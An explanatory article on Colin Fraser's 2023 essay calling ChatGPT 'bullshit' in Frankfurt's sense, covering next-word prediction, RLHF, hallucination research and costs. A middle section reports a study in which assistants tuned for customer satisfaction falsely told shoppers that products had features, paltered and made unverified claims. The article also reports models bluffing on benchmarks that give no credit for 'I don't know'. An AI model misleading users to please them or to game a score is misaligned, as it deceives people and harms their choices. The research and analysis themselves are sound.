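# Colin Fraser's essay "ChatGPT: Automatic expensive BS at scale" (2023)

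## What is the essay, and what did it claim?

"ChatGPT: Automatic expensive BS at scale" is an essay that the data scientist Colin Fraser published on Medium in early 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose, at the end of November 2022, and many articles explaining it to the public appeared in the following months. Fraser argues that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, and so produces text that sounds plausible whether or not it is true. He calls such text "bullshit" in the sense that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word. This account is based on descriptions of the essay, not its text, and the details of Fraser's reasoning below come from things he said or wrote elsewhere.

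Fraser was working at Meta by the spring of 2023 and was still there in 2025, when he gave a long interview about language models. He wrote about the models on the side, and became known for his Medium essays and for posting examples of chatbots failing at tasks that look easy. Some of these tasks were familiar riddles that he had altered so that the usual answer was wrong.

### Predicting the next word

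A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or parts of words). To train one, engineers collect an enormous quantity of text, cut a passage off at some point, and have the model assign a probability to every token that could come next. If the model gave the actual next token a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise it, then moves on to another passage. This is next-word prediction, and the idea is much older than chatbots. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a simple form of it in the mid-twentieth century, which counts which words follow which in a body of text and then guesses the next word from the previous one. Fraser describes a large neural network as taking this idea to an extreme, because its prediction depends on a very complicated function of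 the last several thousand words.

After training, the same model can generate text. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7, "Sydney" 0.2 and everything else together 0.1 (all the numbers here are invented). The program draws one word at random in those proportions, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "Canberra", the next word is "not" with a probability of 0.1, since most sentences would stop there. If it then draws "not", "Sydney" follows with a probability of 0.8. Ignoring the comma, the chance of the answer "Canberra, not Sydney" is therefore 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.056.

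In two runs out of ten, though, the first draw is "Sydney". The program then continues as before, and the probability of "Sydney, not Canberra" might be 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01. The program never checks its answer against an atlas. It produces the true answer more often because that answer fits better with what people have written. An operator can also set the program to always choose the most likely word, which makes the output repeatable but adds no check on whether it is true.

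Murray Shanahan, a scientist at DeepMind, made the same point in a December 2022 paper that the newsletter Read Max later excerpted. He argued that someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of a vast body of English text, though they may think they are asking about the Moon. Max Read, who writes the newsletter, liked the precision of this account but also found it uncomfortable, because a human brain might do something similar when a person hears the question.

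In the 2025 interview, Fraser further concluded that a language model's predictions have a correct answer in training but not in use. He compared it with a program that detects birds in photographs. That program does the same job in use as in training, and a photograph always either contains a bird or doesn't. In training, a language model predicts a token that the engineers have hidden, and that token is the right answer. When a user types "hello", there is no hidden text, so there is no correct next token, only continuations that are more or less likely. Even after "what is two plus two?", "four" is a good first word, and so is "the" if the sentence continues as "the sum of two plus two is four".

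Fraser allows for the objection that the user's question has a right answer even if the next token does not. He said one hopes that the model turns the question into some internal representation of a sum and then does the addition. He considers whether it does so a complicated question, and it can't be answered from the training objective alone.

### From base model to ChatGPT

A model with only this training is a base model. Fraser calls it a foundation model and says its output is something like an average of all its training text, and can be false, offensive or just weird. A base model given a question may answer it or produce five more questions, because lists of questions are also common on the web.

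Companies therefore train the model further before they sell it. *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT* (2023) reports that OpenAI made ChatGPT by applying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to a model from its GPT-3.5 series. *ChatGPT and a New Academic Reality* (2023) describes the stages of this work. Engineers first train the model on examples of good answers, many of them written by people (supervised fine-tuning). People then compare the model's answers, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Finally, an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the language model in small steps towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

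RLHF makes it harder to say what the model is predicting when it produces the "next word". Fraser said that a base model predicts the next word according to all the text people have ever produced, and one can at least imagine what that means. After RLHF, the output is a balance between that prediction and a guess, possibly wrong, about what will please the raters. Technically, he said, the aim is to maximise the chance that a reader gives the output a thumbs up.

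Describing ChatGPT as predicting the next word leaves out the effect of RLHF, which matters for Fraser's thesis. Raters often prefer a true answer to a false one, so RLHF can make a model more accurate. But this works only as far as raters can tell the difference, and an answer that merely looks right to a hurried rater earns the same reward as one that is right.

### What Frankfurt meant by the word

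The other half of the thesis comes from Frankfurt's *On bullshit* (1988), an essay first published in the journal *Raritan* two years earlier. Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from lies. A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he is trying to steer his listener away from it. He inserts one falsehood at a particular point and has to make it fit with the true things around it. A bullshitter will make up the surrounding facts too, if need be, and "does not care whether the things he says describe reality correctly".

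Frankfurt illustrates this with a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew the philosopher in Cambridge in the 1930s, was in a nursing home after having her tonsils out. When he telephoned, she told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted and replied that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt admits that this reaction, if it happened, was absurdly intolerant, but he thinks he can see what provoked it. Pascal had described her state without trying to get it right. This was neither a lie, since she did feel bad, nor a careless mistake. Frankfurt takes such "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit.

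Bullshit therefore need not be false. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still defective because of how it was made. A chatbot's correct answer could likewise be bullshit, and a falling error rate would not by itself refute the charge. Frankfurt also holds that people cannot avoid bullshit when they have to talk about things they do not know. A chatbot designed to reply to whatever anyone types is in a similar position.

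Frankfurt's definition of bullshit fits language models less well in other respects. His bullshitter hides the fact that the truth of his statements is not his central interest. In a "bull session", friends try out opinions that nobody will hold them to. What they say is just as loosely tied to what they believe, but Frankfurt does not count it as bullshit because nobody is pretending otherwise. His definition therefore needs a speaker with a state of mind and something to conceal, and it is far from obvious that a language model has either. Philosophers were still arguing over the label in 2024, when Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater defended it in a journal article titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Language Log borrowed that title for a post.

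### Other critics in the same months

Fraser was one of several people to make this charge that winter, and some had made it in print before the new year. Eleven days after ChatGPT's release, the writer Kenan Malik (2022), in *Mimic, Bullshitter and Machine*, told readers of the *Observer* that the program finds statistical regularities in human writing and uses them to predict what comes next. As a result, Malik wrote, ChatGPT had told users that nine women can have one baby in one month, that a kilo of beef is heavier than a kilo of compressed air, and that eating crushed glass is good for the health. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had banned answers from ChatGPT because so many looked plausible but were wrong. Malik was not the first to make the charge either, since he took the phrase "fluent bullshitter" from another critic.

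Malik's underlying argument differs from Fraser's. He expected the next model, GPT-4, to make fewer errors, but thought a problem of meaning would remain, because a computer manipulates symbols without regard to what they stand for. A person could accept that and still think the program's answers reliable, much as people trust a pocket calculator.

In January 2023, Crooked Timber's *What CHATGPT Reveals about the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education* used the word "bullshit" in an argument about universities. It complained that students could already bullshit their way through college classes if an expensive school had taught them to write passable paragraphs. On this view, ChatGPT exposed a weakness in what teachers were already rewarding.

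Dan McQuillan (2023), a lecturer in creative and social computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, went much further in February. He called ChatGPT a "bullshit generator" and its method a "computational guessing game". If a sentence makes sense to the reader, he argued, the guess was good enough to get past the reader's own filter. He thought that RLHF only "makes for a better brand of bullshit", and that ChatGPT becomes more harmful as it improves because the remaining errors are harder to spot. The rest of his article is political. He presents the technology as a means of replacing workers or making their jobs insecure, and calls on readers to resist it. These political claims don't follow from how a language model works, and readers can accept his description of the guessing game without sharing his politics.

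The economist and columnist Tim Harford made the argument closest to Fraser's thesis in a column carried by the NZ Herald (2023). Harford starts from Frankfurt's distinction between the liar and the bullshitter, and warns of bullshit on an "undreamt-of scale". His main example comes from David Smerdon, an economist at the University of Queensland, who had asked ChatGPT for the most cited economics paper of all time. ChatGPT named *A Theory of Economic History* by Douglass North and Robert Thomas, a paper that doesn't exist. It gave the date as 1969 and the journal as the *Journal of Economic History*, and credited the paper with over 30,000 citations.

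Smerdon guesses that the title arose from next-word prediction. Highly cited economics papers often have "theory" and "economic" in their titles, and "history" is a likely continuation of "a theory of economic". North was a Nobel laureate and much-cited economic historian who had written a book with Thomas. Each piece is likely given the others, but the whole is a hallucination, the usual term for a false statement that a model presents as fact. Harford concludes that ChatGPT deals in plausibility, not truth, because it has a model of what people tend to write and no model of the world. The example supports the claim about plausibility well, but one invented citation is slim evidence that ChatGPT has no model of the world.

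Not everyone who used the word "bullshit" meant quite the same thing. Frontline (2023), an Indian magazine, reported that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had also called much of ChatGPT's output bullshit, and defined Frankfurt's term as speech "intended to persuade without regard for the truth". Frankfurt requires a pretence rather than an intention to persuade, and a chatbot might have either one without the other.

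### Reception

There is little sign that Fraser's essay stood out among these. It may well have had many readers on Medium, but searches turn up no discussion thread about it, no citation of it and no published reply. By contrast, *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models*, an academic paper from March 2023, lists McQuillan's article in its references, in the version that *Vice* ran as "ChatGPT Is a Bullshit Generator Waging Class War".

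Fraser said people talk most about a different essay of his, "Who are we talking to when we talk to these bots?", which Read Max recommended in the spring of 2023 as one of the best pieces on ChatGPT. Fraser argues there that "ChatGPT" is a fictional character whose lines a language model writes, and that the chat window creates a powerful illusion of somebody on the other side. He says the user and the model are writing a document together that reads like the transcript of a conversation.

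The two essays fit together. Fraser writes that the traits OpenAI gave its character include "honest" and "truthful." A novelist can write an honest character without believing what the character says. Similarly, the ChatGPT character's honesty would not be evidence that the process producing its lines tracks the truth.

Others reached the fictional view independently or developed it. In *You've never talked to a language model* (2023), Ben Schmidt argued that the model is in effect predicting both sides of the conversation, though the software lets it write only one, and that the chatbot is no more real than Hamlet. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, the philosopher Fintan Mallory tries to explain how people learn things from chatbot output, which should be meaningless on standard theories because nothing is intended by it. He proposes that users engage in a kind of make-believe.

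*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) opposes this view. It defends what it calls realism about characters, the claim that a user talks to a character that really exists and has a mind. It treats these characters as different in kind from fictional ones like Frodo Baggins, and takes no position on whether they are conscious. If this realism is right, Frankfurt's question about whether the speaker cares about truth can be asked of both the model and the character, and the answers might differ.

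## Does predicting the next word make a chatbot indifferent to truth?

The argument that leads from next-word prediction to bullshit has three premises:

1. A chatbot is a program for predicting the next word.
2. The best prediction follows what people write, whether or not it is true.
3. A program that works this way is indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense.

If all three claims are true, ChatGPT's output is bullshit even when it is correct. The claim about the best prediction is close to a mathematical fact, though it covers less than it seems to. The other two claims are easier to doubt.

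### What the training rewards

Suppose that many web pages ask whether an astronaut on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. The true answer is no, but let 70% of the pages say "yes" and 30% "no" (the figures are invented). A model in training gives "yes" some probability q and "no" the rest, 1 − q. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, so the average penalty over these pages is

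−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

This has a minimum of 0.61 at q = 0.7. A model that split its probability evenly would average 0.69, and one that gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 0.9 would average 1.64. Training would therefore push the second model back towards the misconception. The best prediction would still be 70/30 if the Wall were visible from the Moon, because the formula includes the proportions of the two answers but not which one is true.

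The example ignores how the pages differ in the text before the answer. "No" might be far more likely than "yes" in an astronaut's memoir, and far less likely on a page of pub trivia. To predict well on both, a model has to learn both answers and which kind of writer gives each.

Knowing facts can also make text easier to predict. A model that can add will predict the end of every correct sum on the web, including sums it has never seen. Wrong sums are harder to predict because people make different mistakes. On this view, training a model to predict the next word also trains it, to some extent, to track the truth.

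Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models trained from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a mistake. Krestnikov measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution, compared with all the wrong solutions that the program generating the mistakes could have produced. A model that merely copied the frequencies would give the correct solution 50%.

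When the mistakes were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) gave the correct solution 59% of the time. With four random mistakes for every correct solution, it gave the correct one 36% of the time, whereas copying those proportions would give 20%. But when all the mistakes followed a single false rule, the model gave the correct solution 49% of the time, showing no preference for it. Once the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model favoured the false solution in 72% of comparisons. Models also did not favour the true version of Wikipedia paragraphs in which every "Paris" had been changed to "Tokyo".

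So the models favor the truth over scattered errors, but mostly not over consistent ones. In one of Krestnikov's experiments, they did slightly favor the truth over a single false rule, for reasons that remain unclear. A popular misconception is more like a consistent error, since the people who hold it all give the same wrong answer. The 70/30 example therefore still holds for shared misconceptions, but it is a poor guide to errors in general. These models are tiny by commercial standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about production models.

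A program can also answer correctly without any preference for the truth. If half of all texts give the right answer and the rest are split equally among five wrong ones, each wrong answer appears in only 10% of texts, so a program that always chooses the most likely word will be right every time. Krestnikov withdrew an earlier argument after finding that it relied on mistaking this effect for a preference.

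### Facts without a pattern

Even a web without a single falsehood would not cure the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly by researchers at OpenAI, prove this by comparing two jobs: writing statements, and sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting. One counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as invalid otherwise. A model that almost never wrote errors would then be good at sorting. It follows that where nobody could learn to sort, the model must write errors. Roughly,

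rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in sorting,

minus two corrections that are usually small for a base model.

Birthdays are the standard example, because nothing else about a person predicts the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the proof implies that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it appears many times. But when the team asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

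*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version in *Nature*, has a diagram in which next-word prediction "optimizes plausibility, not correctness". This is very nearly Fraser's thesis, now supported by a proof.

Critics draw some conclusions that the proof does not support. The errors come from fitting the model to a body of text, by whatever method, and the proof never uses the fact that the model works one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues consider that fact no more significant than people speaking one word at a time. The errors are also unavoidable only for a model that keeps to that fit. A program that had a list of stored answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain summary of the work, likewise says that hallucinations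 are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. But the proof defines hallucination as any departure from the correct answer, which would seem to include "I don't know."

### Indifference or a missing guarantee?

As Fraser told Ben Riley in the 2025 interview, a user's question has no hidden continuation for the model to match, but this doesn't show that the model is indifferent to truth. A pupil who learns addition from a textbook with the answers in the back may well be able to add up a restaurant bill correctly later, though nobody has printed the total. A model in use likewise applies whatever it learned in training, which could be a way of working out sums or a habit of imitating people who do them. The lack of a hidden continuation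 doesn't show which it learned. It does mean that nothing corrects the model when it goes wrong, so the user has no guarantee that its answer is right.

Fraser has some evidence for imitation. He found that even the best models of the time began to fail at sums of around 40 digits, and he concluded that a model which gets such a sum wrong "wasn't adding". That conclusion seems too quick, because people also make mistakes when they add long numbers by hand. The pattern of a model's mistakes would be better evidence of whether it was adding than the fact that it made some.

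There is also evidence that models hold information about their own reliability. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work from 2022 in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions. When they gave an answer a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's chart for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The better-calibrated version had been trained only to predict the next word, which counts against the idea that such training leaves a model with no information about what is true. But exam questions are a favourable case, because the letter that follows a question in a text is usually the right answer, so predicting the text is nearly the same as predicting the truth.

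### Soft and hard bullshit

Whether a chatbot is indifferent to truth depends on what indifference can mean for a program. Hicks, Humphries and Slater divide Frankfurt's concept of bullshit in two. Soft bullshit is anything a speaker produces without regard for the truth. Hard bullshit also requires an attempt to deceive the audience about the speaker's aims. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, calls the hard sense closer to Frankfurt "in at least some moods" and thinks Frankfurt means the soft sense at other times.

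The soft sense of "bullshit" is too broad, though it spares critics from having to show that ChatGPT has intentions. A speaking clock has no regard for the truth either, but few people would call its announcements bullshit, because a mechanism makes them depend on the actual time. For a machine, the useful question is whether anything makes its output depend on what is true.

In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) defines a model as bullshitting if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Fisher argues that language models can do this but don't have to, given suitable guardrails, so whether a model bullshits depends on how it works.

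Some of what chatbots produce can't be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) describe telling Microsoft's Copilot that one of its wrong answers had cost them $130. It replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this was. An apology can be sincere or insincere, but not accurate or inaccurate, so they conclude that the charge of bullshit in Frankfurt's exact sense "doesn't stick". They don't extend this objection to a chatbot's factual statements. They still judge the apologies harshly, because chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, with or without grounds. One could call this bullshit in a wider sense, meaning indifference to who has wronged whom.

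### Measuring the gap between belief and claim

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference directly. They reject the view of Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu that an AI has no real beliefs and that any bullshit must come from its designers' intentions. For their purposes, a model's belief in a statement is the probability it gives to "true" when someone puts the statement to it as a multiple-choice question. They compare this number, p, with what the model actually tells a user, y, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The Bullshit Index is

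1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p and y over many statements.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 (again invented). If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is about 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it does the reverse, r is about −0.99 and the index is again about 0.01, because a liar's claims depend on his beliefs as much as an honest person's do. But if it asserts the statements at 0.9 and 0.1 and denies the other two, r is zero and the index is 1. The index thus keeps Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. It also gives a low score to a model that makes an honest mistake by faithfully reporting false beliefs.

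Their main experiment used 1,200 scenarios from a simulated online shop. In each, an assistant helps a customer choose between three products, and the customer, who can see only the prices, asks for a certain feature. The team varied whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it lacked it, or didn't know either way. They ran this on two of Meta's open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after a round of RLHF that rewarded customer satisfaction. The table gives the share of answers in which the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

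| What the assistant knew | Llama-2-7b before RLHF | Llama-2-7b after | Llama-3-8b before RLHF | Llama-3-8b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 76.5% | 94.5% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 22.3% | 79.1% | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 18.8% | 70.9% | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After RLHF, both assistants said yes most of the time regardless of the facts. The Bullshit Index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.285. The models' beliefs changed much less than their claims, so Liang and colleagues describe the models as still representing the truth but no longer being committed to reporting it.

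They also sorted misleading answers into four categories:

- **Empty rhetoric** is fluent language with no substance, such as praise of a red car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- **Paltering** uses true statements to mislead. An adviser might mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risks.
- **Weasel words** avoid any firm statement, as in "studies suggest our product may help".
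- **Unverified claims** are confident assertions without evidence.

In one example, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before RLHF, the assistant replied that two of the three sets did not specify their panel type and the third was not OLED. After RLHF, it said that the first two could offer "superior picture quality with deeper blacks".

In the shop, RLHF raised the frequency of paltering by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. Paltering also became nearly twice as harmful to customers' choices. The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than four in five. The increases in bullshit were smaller on two other tests, at about 8 to 10% on the team's own BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios across 100 assistant roles, and about 4 to 10% on a set of political questions.

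Factors other than RLHF also had an effect. In tests on other models, asking the model to reason step by step before answering increased empty rhetoric and paltering. Telling it to serve a company's interests as well as the user's increased all four categories. On political topics, weasel words were the most common category.

The category figures deserve some caution because a language model did the sorting. It agreed with the majority of human judges 70 to 90% of the time, but the humans agreed little with one another. The figures in the table are more reliable, since the team knew whether each product had the feature.

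Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that RLHF creates a reward landscape in which "truth carries no gradient". In the shop, pleasing the customer conflicted with telling the truth, and the raters rewarded pleasing the customer.

The "before" columns matter as much to Fraser's argument as the "after" columns. Before this round of RLHF, the models' claims followed the facts fairly well, and most of their indifference to truth came from training to please customers. The experiment can't rule out a contribution from next-word prediction, because the models could already act as shop assistants at the start and so were not base models. But it suggests that indifference to truth can come from a later stage of training.

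### When a program checks the answer

Training on checkable answers departs even further from next-word prediction than RLHF does. Engineers give the model a math problem or programming task and have it make many attempts. A program then checks each final answer or runs the code, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities are no longer just estimates of what a human writer would put next.

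In the Great Wall example, suppose a checker awards one point for "no" and nothing for "yes". The average reward is then 1 − q, which is largest when q = 0. The best value of q therefore depends on the truth, or at least the checker's record of it, rather than on how many web pages give the answer "yes".

Kalai and colleagues give an example of the difference this can make. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which the company trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. Spelling helps because the model otherwise processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". The two models differ in more than one way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking answers. Fraser finds the role of such reasoning mysterious. He has watched DeepSeek's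 model reach the right answer, express doubt about it and then repeat the same reasoning.

Training a model against a checker can also reward bluffing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model the penalty for a mistake in advance. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong one loses three, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

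Under such rules, four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more often as the penalty for mistakes rose. They therefore had some information about which of their answers were unreliable, and could act on it. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" to every question.

Those were factual questions with known answers. Much of what people ask a chatbot, such as whether a contract is fair or why a friend has stopped writing, has no answer that a program could check. For these questions, the model relies on what it learned from predicting text and from training on raters' preferences, and on whatever carries over from the problems that a program could check.

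## What difference do cost and scale make?

Chatbot output could be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense and still do little harm if there were not much of it or if readers could easily spot the errors. The title of Fraser's essay describes the output as automatic, expensive and produced at scale. People who discuss the essay don't report any argument of his about cost, so these are best treated as three separate factual claims. The combination is also a little odd, since people rarely make expensive things in huge quantities unless someone else pays for them.

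### Writing became cheaper than checking

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT's answers within a week of the program's release. According to the site's notice, which the programmer Simon Willison (2022) quoted on his blog, the answers were plausible but often wrong, and very easy to produce. Many of the people posting them were unable or unwilling to check them first. Thousands arrived, and it often took a detailed read by someone who knew the subject to see that an answer was bad. The site relied on volunteers to do this, and they could not keep up.

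This can happen quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a decent answer takes 30 minutes to write by hand and 10 minutes to check. One checker can then keep up with three writers. If a chatbot cuts the writing to one minute, each writer needs ten checkers. A lower error rate would not shorten the queue, because the checkers don't know in advance which answers they could skip. The half hour of work had also discouraged most people who had nothing to say about a programming problem from writing an answer.

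Stack Overflow's moderators decided to punish users for posting ChatGPT's answers "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable", as Vice's *Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT for constantly giving wrong answers* reported. This allowed a moderator to remove a post without working out whether it was right, but moderators still needed some way to recognise the chatbot's work. *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* reports that the site later had a standing policy against AI-written answers and encouraged moderators to use detection software. The article criticises the site for changing course once it had a deal with OpenAI.

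Cheap writing can do damage even when every word is true. In *Plausible Sentence Generators* (2023), the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow describes a dispute with an airline that had stranded him overnight in New York and refused to pay for his hotel. He wrote a factual, stern letter threatening to sue, and a website ran it through a language model, probably ChatGPT. The result frightened even him. It read as if he had hired an expensive law firm, and he thinks the letter's real message was that the sender is angry enough to spend $600 on a threat.

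Suppose that 100 passengers have a grievance and ten would sue (these numbers are again invented). If a lawyer's letter costs $600, perhaps only those ten will send one, and the airline should take every letter seriously. If letters are free, all 100 passengers send one, and only one in ten of them will sue. The airline can then ignore every letter, which also hurts the ten serious claimants. Doctorow expects the same to happen to professors' letters of reference. A friend's department already had ChatGPT write them from a few bullet points, and students were asking for more of them. Long before chatbots, online forms likewise made it easy to write to lawmakers, who began to discount the letters.

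Doctorow calls such tasks "bullshitting", but he uses the word more loosely than Frankfurt. A perfectly truthful chatbot would weaken these signals just as much.

### When a chatbot saves its user time

The person who uses a chatbot also has to check its work. The tool saves time only if

generating + checking + (error rate × redoing) < doing the task by hand.

As an invented example, suppose that a task takes 30 minutes by hand. The chatbot takes one minute, checking its answer takes 10, and 30% of the answers are so bad that the user has to start again by hand. The average time with the chatbot is 1 + 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 20 minutes, which saves 10. If checking takes 25 minutes, the average is 35 and the user loses 5. The formula favors the chatbot because it assumes that the check catches every error.

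Checking time can matter more than the error rate. In the case with the 25-minute check, cutting errors from 30% to 5% would turn a loss of 5 minutes into a saving of only 2.5. Better models do make fewer errors, but they help much more if they become reliable enough for the user to skip the check. The charge of bullshit is also relevant to checking time, because a program that produces plausible text makes errors that look like correct answers, and these take longer to find than obvious nonsense.

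Molly White, a writer best known for criticizing cryptocurrency, gives examples of both kinds of task in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* She asked Anthropic's Claude to proofread a newsletter. Four of its eight corrections were useful, and a fifth identified a real error inside a quotation. A proofreader with that record would be irritating, but White could judge each suggestion in seconds. ChatGPT also wrote her a short program to convert a list of blogs from one file format to another, which she could check by running it. But when she was building a browser extension, a coding assistant kept suggesting plausible code that didn't work, and she eventually turned it off.

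In the first example, skipping the check cuts the user's time from 20 minutes to one, but three answers in ten are wrong. If the user then posts the answer on a site like Stack Overflow, a volunteer has to spend the 10 minutes checking it. The formula can therefore show a large time saving for the user even when the total work has gone up.

### What an answer costs

Early reports described ChatGPT as expensive. On 5 December 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the computing costs "eye-watering" and said that the company would have to charge somehow. Hetzner (2023), in *ChatGPT moves to cash in on its fame*, also reported an estimate by Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland that the program cost $100,000 a day to run. But a single conversation cost little, a couple of cents or more by Altman's estimate (Reuters, 2023).

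The most detailed estimate, $694,444 a day, came from Patel and Ahmad (2023) in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*. They assumed that OpenAI needed 28,936 graphics processors, the chips that run the model, at $1 an hour each, and that 13 million daily users each received 15 responses, or 195 million responses a day. That works out to about 0.36 cents per response. Futurism later repeated this as 36 cents, which is a hundred times too high and would imply a bill of about $70 million a day. Even 0.36 cents was probably too high for a typical exchange because, as Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* points out, the estimate assumed answers of 2,000 tokens, about 1,500 words.

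A third of a cent can add up to a lot of money across enough users. Patel and Ahmad calculated that running ChatGPT on every Google search would cost Google $36 billion a year, though they did not expect anyone to try it.

The price was already falling when Fraser's essay appeared. In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* announced that the company had cut ChatGPT's costs by 90% since December. Outside developers could use the same model for $2 per million tokens, a tenth of the price of its predecessors. The table compares that price with OpenAI's prices in late 2026, taken from Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The last column shows the price of producing 500 tokens, or about 375 words, excluding the charge for reading the question.

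| Model | Date of price | Per million output tokens | Per 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (used in ChatGPT) | March 2023 | $2.00 | 0.1 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | $0.50 | 0.025 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $10.00 | 0.5 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $40.00 | 2 cents |

Whether prices have fallen since early 2023 depends on what one compares. OpenAI's cheapest model in the table costs a quarter as much as ChatGPT's model did in March 2023, and its best one costs twenty times as much. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the median price of a million tokens across the market fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. But OpenAI was charging only about $2 for ChatGPT's model that March, and the fall from that price is much smaller.

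The cost of a fixed level of performance is more informative. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues multiplied token prices by the number of tokens that models used on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The price of a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025, though the programming data were too sparse to be sure. Over the same period, the cost of running the best model at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can be true because better results often take many more tokens, most of them used for reasoning. For example, if the price per token falls tenfold but a slightly better score needs a hundred times as many tokens, that score costs ten times as much.

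A low price might only mean that the seller is taking a loss, so Gundlach and colleagues also looked at models that anyone may download and run, where competition leaves little room for a markup. On the science and mathematics tests, the price of reaching a given score with these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Much of the fall therefore seems to come from better technology.

### What OpenAI spends

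OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Reportedly Lost $540 Million Developing ChatGPT in 2022* (2023). In 2025 it spent about $34 billion in total against revenue of about $13 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). It spent roughly $19 billion of this on research and development, more than its entire revenue, and almost $6 billion on sales and marketing.

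OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The company lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, from the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026).

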